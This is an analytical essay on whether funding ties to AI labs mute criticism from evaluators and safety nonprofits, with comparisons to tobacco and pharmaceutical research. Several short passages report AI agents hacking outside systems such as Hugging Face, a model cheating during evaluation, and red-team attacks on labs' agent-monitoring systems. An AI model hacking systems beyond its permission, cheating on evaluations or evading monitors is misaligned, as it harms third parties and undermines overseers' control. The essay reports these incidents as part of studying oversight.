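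METR was fairly positive about the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but suggested improvements. It published reviews of two versions, with an appendix on how they differed.

The May 2026 review was much harsher. Anthropic had assessed the risk that AI would automate AI research, and METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had "a number of significant issues" with the rigour of the argument. In particular, it thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little information about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

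A captured evaluator would avoid a sentence like this, and METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to go public. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public cannot see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR has also tended to criticise Anthropic's arguments more than its conclusions. The October 2026 commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised what was probably METR's next review with the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A lab can accept that verdict much more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous. But the verdict may also be right, since a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is poor.

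METR's account of evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 was more positive than its May 2026 review of Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward" and said that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had increased METR's confidence in the results. It also reported many cases of the model cheating. The comparison is loose because METR was describing its own evaluation of GPT-5, but was judging Anthropic's reasoning in the review.

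The closest match is a pair of exercises in 2026 that METR summarized in almost the same words. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported "several novel vulnerabilities". In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR reported "a number of novel vulnerabilities".

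METR has published more criticism of Anthropic's safety reasoning than of OpenAI's. From October 2025 to November 2026 it listed five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI was one review of the methods behind its gpt-oss experiments. Anthropic invited its reviews, which partly explains the difference. Evaluators find more to criticise when a lab gives them access, so a lab that refuses may look better than it should. Evaluators who want more invitations have a reason to be gentle with the most open lab, but METR gave that lab, Anthropic, its harshest published verdict.

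METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, so that its timing would not depend on when a company released a model. METR first gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement as reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR can therefore publish its own conclusions, but a company can still withhold evidence that would make a harsh conclusion convincing.

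### An admission about OpenAI

The clearest evidence of restraint concerns OpenAI, in which METR has no known financial stake. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

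OpenAI redacted non-public information from the two nonprofits' report, and the nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this risk "shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report".

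By their own account, the evaluators muted their criticism, though they thought the effect was limited. This fits the theory that evaluators hold back to keep access for themselves and others. It does not fit the theory that Moskovitz's shares or friendships with Anthropic's founders determine what METR publishes, because those ties would give METR no reason to spare OpenAI. The investigators also told readers about the pressure, which evaluators trying to please a lab would have had no reason to do. Readers still can't tell how the report would have read without that pressure.

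### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, reports that METR would get access to employees and internal transcripts, and that Anthropic left open the possibility of an extension. METR's list of publications up to 5 November, roughly when the eight weeks ended, contained no report on the four incidents, though investigations can overrun, as the one at OpenAI did.

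A dispute soon arose over what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

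By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

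The right to object is valuable because it lets METR warn readers that something important is missing. But METR still depends on Anthropic, which chose it and decides whether the arrangement continues. Six people who share an office with the staff they assess will probably make friends there. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company's voluntary offer cannot fully guarantee that protection.

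Newer evaluators have much less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is writing that review knowing that Anthropic will afterwards consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That is a reasonable argument for limiting their access to secrets, but a weaker one for requiring approval to publish their conclusions.

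### Epoch AI and Redwood Research

OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch presented the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, and first acknowledged OpenAI's support that December, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. In January 2025, after complaints that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support, Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and explained that its contract had forbidden it to reveal the funding earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them.

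The contract kept Epoch from disclosing the fact that readers most needed to judge OpenAI's score. It is less clear that the money softened Epoch's findings. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, far below the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. Epoch noted that differences in computing power and in the problems used might explain the gap.

Bass's chain of funding fits Epoch better than METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch publishes the amounts and dates of all large donations, so readers can at least see how much it depends on one funder.

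Redwood Research, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in alongside METR, shows how fragile such funding can be. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million and drew on its reserves. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone withdrew support, since the tax filing doesn't name its donors and a large grant can count as revenue in one year and pay for several. But Redwood has more to fear from the disapproval of Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $25 million over the years, than from OpenAI's. Open Philanthropy has an indirect interest in Anthropic through Moskovitz's shares, so Redwood's willingness to expose weaknesses at OpenAI is a poor test of its independence, and its treatment of Anthropic would be a better one.

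## Do funders pass over the groups that attack the labs?

If donors prefer groups that work well with the labs, their choice of whom to fund can weaken criticism of the labs even if nobody in any group changes what they believe or say. Suppose one group helps labs test their models, another campaigns to stop the labs, and each has $1 million a year. The testers' budget grows by 40% a year and the campaigners' by 5%. After five years the testers have $5.4 million and the campaigners $1.3 million, so the campaigners' share of the combined budget has fallen from half to about a fifth.

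A March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that when Anthropic's staff donate to the groups whose job is to oversee the company, they will favour evaluations that feed into Anthropic's own policies and research that improves its products. Groups such as PauseAI, which want Anthropic to slow down or stop, would get little. The essay argued that donors would not need to coordinate for this to happen. They share colleagues, friends, advisers and a financial interest, and that may be enough to lead them to similar choices.

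The author anticipated the reply that a community is free to fund what it believes in, and defined funding as capture when it erodes a group's capacity to publish findings that threaten the funder, even if the funder is behaving well. Such a bias would also be hard to correct. Funders can't count averted AI catastrophes the way a malaria charity counts the nets it hands out, so they rely on experts to say which work is useful. Many of those experts work at labs or at groups that the same donors support.

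The author called this a concern that deserved investigation, not a finding, and named several things that could weaken the effect. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund it. Funders might also have good conflict-of-interest rules, though the author did not know what they were.

### Three predictions

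If the worry is justified, the author expects to see three things within five years:

1. Money from Anthropic shares makes up a dominant part of AI safety nonprofits' funding, which the author put at more than 40%.
2. Groups whose published work recommends binding limits on frontier development grow more slowly than the field's total funding.
3. METR's budget grows more slowly than the budgets of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial government or non-industry money.

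The author would admit being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The author had no baseline for the 40% figure, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's main private funders, provides a rough one. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving, and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice. If other funding stayed at $1.8 billion, Anthropic's founders and staff would have to give AI safety $1.2 billion a year to reach 40% of the total.

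Under the earlier assumptions about their pledges, they and the company's match would give about $940 million, or 34% of the new total. If a fifth of Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion also counts as Anthropic money because of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, the figure rises to about 42%. Whether the first prediction comes true may therefore depend on a definition that the author did not supply.

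That prediction also concerns dependence, not muted criticism. The prediction about binding limits is a better test, but checking it requires several years of budgets, and slow growth could also mean that donors doubt a group's competence. The prediction about METR already looks doubtful because METR raised about $71 million in six months, although much of that may fall under the exception for non-industry money.

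### What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than others and found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to judge. In October 2017 it still recommended another $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2.65 million, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million. The four grants total $14.6 million, and the largest came while Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board.

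MIRI is not known to have received a general grant from the funder after 2020. It has since moved from mainly technical research to campaigning to halt the development of superintelligence. This is what we would expect if the funder dropped the labs' opponents, but the funder's doubts about MIRI began before Anthropic was founded, and it may have valued MIRI's research more than its campaigning.

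The table compares these choices with those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn donates. All figures except the one for the MATS grant come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The MATS figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, a third-party copy labeled "Failed source check".

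| Recipient | Main activity | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Tallinn's SFF, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | Trains researchers | $23.6 million over two years (2025) | $289,000 |
| Oxford's AI governance initiative | Research | $5.4 million (2025) | $311,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research | $3.0 million (2025) | $756,000 |
| MIRI | Campaigns for a halt | $7.7 million (2020), no known general grant since | $1.6 million |
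| PauseAI US | Campaigns for a halt | No known grant | Not listed |
| ControlAI | Campaigns for binding limits | No known grant | Not listed |

Coefficient Giving does not publish all its AI safety grants, and SFF lists most but not all of its recommendations, so the gaps are not conclusive. Still, the two funders differ greatly. SFF recommended more than five times as much for MIRI as for MATS.

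Coefficient Giving funds advocacy, but it does not seem to fund groups that want to stop the labs. In 2025 it gave Global Shield $2.3 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, and earlier it funded policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

### Elmore's accusation and the funder's reasons

Holly Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities before she founded PauseAI US. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to explore a pause. She now believes that its staff lied to her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She did not repeat the reasons or explain how she had learned the staff's motive. Her post is therefore good evidence that the funder turned her down and that its explanation did not convince her, but not of why it refused.

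PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 in the year after her post, about a thousandth of the value of the AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving made public in 2025. Coefficient Giving could easily have covered that whole budget, so it presumably judged that the money would do too little good or would cause some harm.

One Open Philanthropy employee, speaking only personally, gave reasons in a forum discussion. The employee was unsure what to think of PauseAI. Raising awareness of catastrophic risk seemed good to them, as did a protest at which activists handed Meta's staff a research paper on the risks of releasing models openly. But they thought that demanding a pause might backfire with the experts policymakers trust, and that activists sometimes overstated their claims. They wanted advocates to avoid making enemies where possible, and said Open Philanthropy could not explain its thinking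 more fully in public without undermining its partners' work.

The employee's view of ControlAI is a better test of Elmore's accusation. ControlAI had attacked responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules that Anthropic pioneered, as counterproductive "safety-washing". The employee thought ControlAI should have called them insufficient instead, because harsher criticism might discourage other companies from adopting such rules. Wanting a campaign group to soften its criticism of something Anthropic had championed, when the protest at Meta met with approval, looks a little like a double standard. However, the employee's aim was to encourage every lab to write such rules, and someone with no ties to Anthropic could hold the same view. One employee's remarks also don't establish what the organisation decided or why.

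lukeprog, a more senior grantmaker whose team handled AI governance and policy, defended public criticism of the labs. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", because a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to action. But lukeprog also credited most concrete progress, including company safety policies and export controls on chips, to people working for years behind the scenes. A funder with that view would naturally give more to researchers and policy staff than to protesters. Elmore holds nearly the opposite view, that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause. A supporter commenting on Elmore's *AMA*, a public appeal for money, argued that efforts like PauseAI's, if they won a global moratorium, were close to the only way to survive the next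 five to ten years.

The grantmaker also wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks, that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour, and that the funder's grantees did so too rarely. In the grantmaker's experience, most guesses about why the funder had refused someone were wrong. To answer doubters, the grantmaker posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the labs. When another forum user asked about some of the names, the grantmaker admitted that two of the people listed worked for a publication the funder had never supported. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise the labs, but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often grantees do so.

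Some refusals may have more to do with the donor's reputation. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his public image in 2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, Open Philanthropy could fund only projects that obviously posed little risk to Moskovitz's reputation. The podcast's hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. If Habryka is right, Open Philanthropy would find it hard to fund a protest group even if Moskovitz had never owned shares in Anthropic.

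The grantmaker did acknowledge one limit from the donor, Good Ventures, which had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The grantmaker's team recommended such work to other donors and thought good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic in the same thread replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences largely determined what could exist. The grantmaker disputed the figure. Coefficient Giving now tells applicants for AI governance grants that the money may come from Good Ventures or from more than 20 other philanthropists. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025.

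The critic also guessed that a group that attacked Moskovitz in public could lose his foundation's funding. Habryka's own case suggests that such a loss need not be permanent. In 2026 he announced a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Moskovitz among the programme's first donors.

### What the conflict policy covers

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which by August 2025 was fairly strict about individual staff. Anyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and update it at least yearly. The legal team decides which conflicts are serious and can require the investigator to tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw from the decision. Staff must disclose gifts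 worth more than $50 that they can't decline, and may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

These rules would cover an investigator whose husband runs a charity that wants a grant. They are less clear about an investigator whose husband works at Anthropic and who has to judge an application from PauseAI US, because the policy's examples mostly concern ties to grant recipients. Elmore's accusation is about ties to the company that the applicant attacks. A conscientious employee could report such a tie under "any other interests", and the legal team could act on it, but the summary doesn't state this explicitly.

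The summary also does not cover conflicts of interest that affect the whole institution, such as Moskovitz's Anthropic shares or the donations that Coefficient Giving may hope to attract from Anthropic's staff. Recusal could hardly solve that problem, because every employee works for the same organisation and depends on the same donors. The summary does not commit the funder to telling applicants or the public about conflicts, or to recording why it refused anyone. The unpublished policy may contain more, but under the public version an applicant like Elmore has no way to find out whether a conflict affected her case.

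### An investor who pays for restrictions

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, but his record mostly contradicts the idea that a stake in the company leads a funder to avoid its opponents. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants. Besides the money for MIRI, these included $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo; $1.1 million for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models; and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracked what the labs did about safety. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money.

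SFF's method also limits how far Tallinn's own interests can influence the grants. In 2025, twelve evaluators each estimated how much good every extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, and a program used the estimates to calculate grants, which he could then adjust. This process has conflicts of interest too, because two of the evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Their six-person panel recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's grant, and a different panel recommended the rest. About $1.4 million of MIRI's SFF funding also depended on MIRI raising matching donations.

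One critic of Tallinn's investment told him that buying shares in an AI company could look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to speak out against the company later. Tallinn agreed. He said the danger of signalling approval had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky at the time. But he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. He described his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it.

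The same critic asked Tallinn to publish any concerns about a company before investing in it. Tallinn answered that he almost never worried that a start-up would do more harm than good, except in AI, and did not promise to publish his concerns. The critic also thought Tallinn's proposed restrictions were too complicated to put real pressure on the labs, and suggested funding local campaigns against data centres. Tallinn replied that his list of priorities badly needed an update and passed the criticism on to the people drafting the update.

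Tallinn shows that a funder can own part of a lab and still support people who want to restrain it. But he is unusual because he was worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic employees who become donors may be more attached to the company. His share of the field's private funding is also shrinking. By the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures, SFF provided about 6% in 2025 and would provide less than 2% in 2026.

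His fund also complicates Elmore's accusation. She has named SFF among PauseAI US's supporters, but the group's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund included the line "SFF main round did us dirty!" SFF funds some of Anthropic's strongest opponents and still passed over PauseAI US at least once, so evaluators can evidently turn the group down for reasons other than protecting Anthropic.

### Money from Anthropic itself

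Labs also give to AI safety directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023, with Tallinn and several foundations. The fund has more than $10 million for safety research and standardised evaluations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This fits the forum essay's prediction that industry money would favour such work.

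Anthropic's largest known gift to advocacy fits the pattern less neatly. Early in 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. That is 45 times PauseAI US's planned budget. In its announcement, as quoted by Futurism, Anthropic said that AI developers should serve the public good, "not just their own interests".

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could not be used to influence federal elections, a restriction Anthropic had imposed. Many news outlets had assumed that the money would help elect candidates who favoured regulation, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government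 contractors.

Anthropic's money can still pay to educate the public about AI policy, which can be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action has run advertisements praising a New Jersey congressman and telling voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Such advertisements don't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because they don't tell anyone how to vote. But Public First Action cannot use the money to directly match Leading the Future, a rival group that favours lighter regulation. That group says it has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

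Anthropic would not have made this gift if it wanted only to avoid regulation. But the money went to a group that seeks rules for the whole industry, not one that wants Anthropic to stop, and the rival group has ties to Anthropic's main competitor. The gift may also give Public First Action a reason not to criticise Anthropic. The group's leader said it had raised nearly $50 million, and if that total includes the gift, Anthropic supplied about 40% of it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for using a type of nonprofit that obscures its donors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well it could survive without Anthropic's support.

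## What does research on industry funding in other fields lead us to expect?

Outsiders can't observe what a group like Public First Action would say if Anthropic had never funded it. Medical researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing the many studies that address the same question but have different funders. The most striking difference they have found between such studies is in research on tobacco.

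### Passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. A review article summarises earlier research, so the authors could all draw on much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75.

Bero later wrote, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding than reviews finding harm. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gap sound larger than it is. Among reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 29 of 31 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) among the others, so the share was about seven times as high.

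Barnes and Bero tested whether the quality of the reviews, peer review, the health effects covered or the year of publication explained the gap, and none did. But these checks could not show what the reviews' authors had believed before they had ties to the industry. Tobacco companies recruited scientists who would help their case, so some of the gap probably reflects whom they chose rather than the money's effect on anyone's judgement. Bero also has a declared interest, since the American Cancer Society and a Californian research programme on tobacco-related disease paid for her work.

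### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from a network that pools medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50% of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67% of sponsored ones would.

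The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on whether sponsored studies played down side effects, too few to tell. In six papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of independent studies did, which suggests that some authors described their findings too favourably.

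Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). Careful methods therefore don't rule out a bias towards the sponsor.

These comparisons are weakened by the fact that companies don't choose at random which trials to pay for. They may sponsor products they already have good reason to expect will work, while universities test less promising ones. Comparing studies of the same drug for the same disease removes much of this problem. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that, among papers pooling the results of earlier trials, 40% of those with industry support recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but an earlier study by the same researchers matched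 such papers closely by drug and disease and found a difference that was very unlikely to be chance.

The size of the effect varies between fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) described an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded solely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

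*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 infant formula trials and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials and 7 of 11 independent ones. With so few independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real effect.

### What funders change

Sponsors rarely need false data to get results they like. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the Cochrane reviewers listed several other methods, including influencing how researchers frame the question, design the study and analyse the data, and which results they report. Tobacco companies' internal documents, which lawsuits made public, show these methods in practice.

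The simplest method was to choose the research questions. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Outside scientists reviewed one set of its projects, and 70% of those dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed another set, and almost two thirds of those did concern second-hand smoke, but most measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than how it affected their health. Law firms working for the industry also paid for research into genes, stress and low-protein diets as influences on disease.

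Companies could also decline to publish. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its executives decided which findings to release. They held back evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The laboratory's published work included a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

The industry selected people as well as projects. It assembled teams of scientific consultants around the world "to keep the controversy alive", according to notes of a 1988 meeting. Most of Bero's examples involve research that may have been accurate in what it covered, but she also describes outright falsification. A congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated data in a study claiming that good ventilation could keep smoky rooms clean.

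Two of these methods, choosing the question and choosing the researcher, can shift attention from a company's conduct to other causes of harm. Even if every study is sound, readers who see a hundred on diet and lung disease but few on cigarettes will get a false impression of which causes matter most.

### Technology companies and their critics

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies influence research in similar ways. Their perspective article argues from examples and does not measure how often the problem occurs. They call it "industrial selection" when a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work. In heart medicine, for example, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective,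 and some of those scientists became prominent with the help of that money.

The article also describes "industrial distraction", in which companies support real research that points to other causes of harm. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on obesity and lack of exercise. In technology, the authors think, this tactic usually shifts blame from a product's design to its users. They cite a study in which Facebook, now Meta, argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation.

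One of their examples resembles a double standard. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they counted results that would arise by chance up to 10% of the time if there were no real effect. Studies with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform, but the researchers judged the drop not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested. It would have counted under the looser standard. But such corrections are good practice in a study with many outcomes, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide a harm.

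Meta also had to approve the experimental designs in that election project, and the observer who oversaw it called the arrangement "independence by permission". METR depends on labs for access, which raises the same concern.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to count how many computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from a list of large technology companies that included Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They classed professors as AI ethics faculty if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

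| Group | Direct company funding at some point | Any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All professors with known funding | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI ethics faculty with known funding | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The researchers couldn't find enough information on another 16 ethics faculty. Even if none of those 16 had a tie, 65% of the whole group would have one. However, the definition of a tie is very broad, and a single internship or small award is enough. Among professors working on AI in general, 48 of 83, also 58%, had received direct funding, so the companies don't seem to have favoured ethics researchers.

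Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. They could hardly have done so using their broader measure, because they found only one ethics researcher known to have no ties. Anyone looking for an untied comparison group within the AI safety community is likely to face the same difficulty.

The project's title alludes to a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists, but Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the comparison's limits. They studied only elite universities, had no internal documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits, and did not claim that technology companies intended to distort research. They also accepted that most people think these companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of AI are harder to trace than deaths from smoking. They used the comparison partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers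 had insisted that peer review was protection enough. The comparison may make complacent readers take the problem more seriously, but it is not evidence that the two industries are alike.

Disclosure in the field is inconsistent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article calling for a high standard of evidence before strict AI regulation had undisclosed company affiliations. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company co-founders. The article was updated in October 2024 with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not specify which. Readers needed to know about these affiliations, though their existence does not show that they changed anyone's argument.

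Researchers can also depend on companies without receiving a grant. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from a 2022 language processing conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, a kind of tool that comes mostly from industry. They said this was not proof of capture. Safety researchers who study Claude or ChatGPT depend on companies in a similar way.

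### The critics who left New America

The best-known dispute over technology industry money and public criticism took place at New America, a Washington think tank. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt had given it millions of dollars, and Schmidt had chaired its board. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who led its Open Markets team, which worked on monopoly power, published a statement praising the European Commission for fining Google €2.4 billion. He and his team had left by the end of August.

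Lynn said Schmidt had complained about the statement and that New America had pushed the team out under pressure from Google. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, denied it and said Lynn had to leave because he had repeatedly refused to meet the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. Google denied any part in the decision. But in an earlier email about one of Lynn's conferences, Slaughter had warned him that he was endangering other people's funding.

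Both sides could be partly right. A manager who worries about a donor may find an outspoken colleague harder to work with, even if the donor asks for nothing. Lynn's team could still criticize Google as an independent institute, but New America had lost its main critics of the company.

Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt research. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, after a group criticised Google's influence on academics, Google questioned the group's work because the group received funding from Oracle, another technology company.

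### How far this carries over to AI safety

The drug and tobacco studies apply most directly where a lab itself pays, as OpenAI did for Epoch AI's benchmark and Anthropic did with its gift to Public First Action. Most AI safety money comes from philanthropists, whose interests are more mixed. Tobacco executives picked projects to protect cigarette sales. Moskovitz's philanthropy and Tallinn have stakes in Anthropic, but they also fund work on the dangers of the AI it builds.

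A philanthropist's beliefs can also create bias. Bero expects all interest groups to select evidence for positions they already hold, and public health groups to emphasise harm. By the same reasoning, donors who think AI could kill everyone will tend to support people who say so. This might make the field exaggerate the danger even while its ties to Anthropic make it kinder to that company.

The output also differs, because trials have protocols and results that other people can count, whereas people don't have to register the criticism they plan to make or explain why it never appeared. The gap was much larger for the passive smoking reviews, where authors had a lot of room for judgement, than for drug studies. Public criticism leaves even more room, so it may be easier to influence. But the tobacco industry was also unusually determined to mislead, and we can't separate the two explanations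 with these data.

Before looking at what anyone in AI safety has said, then, we can reasonably expect a modest effect. Direct payment from a lab probably softens criticism of that lab somewhat, mainly by influencing which people get funded and which subjects they take up. Grants from donors who own lab shares probably have a smaller effect, and its direction is less certain.

We can infer little about a particular person from either expectation. Even if sponsorship fully explained Cochrane's 1.34 ratio, about three quarters of the sponsored studies with favourable conclusions would have reached them anyway.

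This research gives less support to the idea that ties lead people to blame race dynamics. Companies that fund research as a distraction usually shift blame outside their industry, to users or to people who don't exercise. Blaming a race keeps the blame inside the industry and often leads to demands for rules that would bind every lab. Tobacco companies had no reason to fund research concluding that cigarettes kill and that competition keeps manufacturers selling them. The parallel is closer for individual executives, because blaming the race can condemn a whole industry and still spare the people who run it.

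## Whom does the community criticise, and how harshly?

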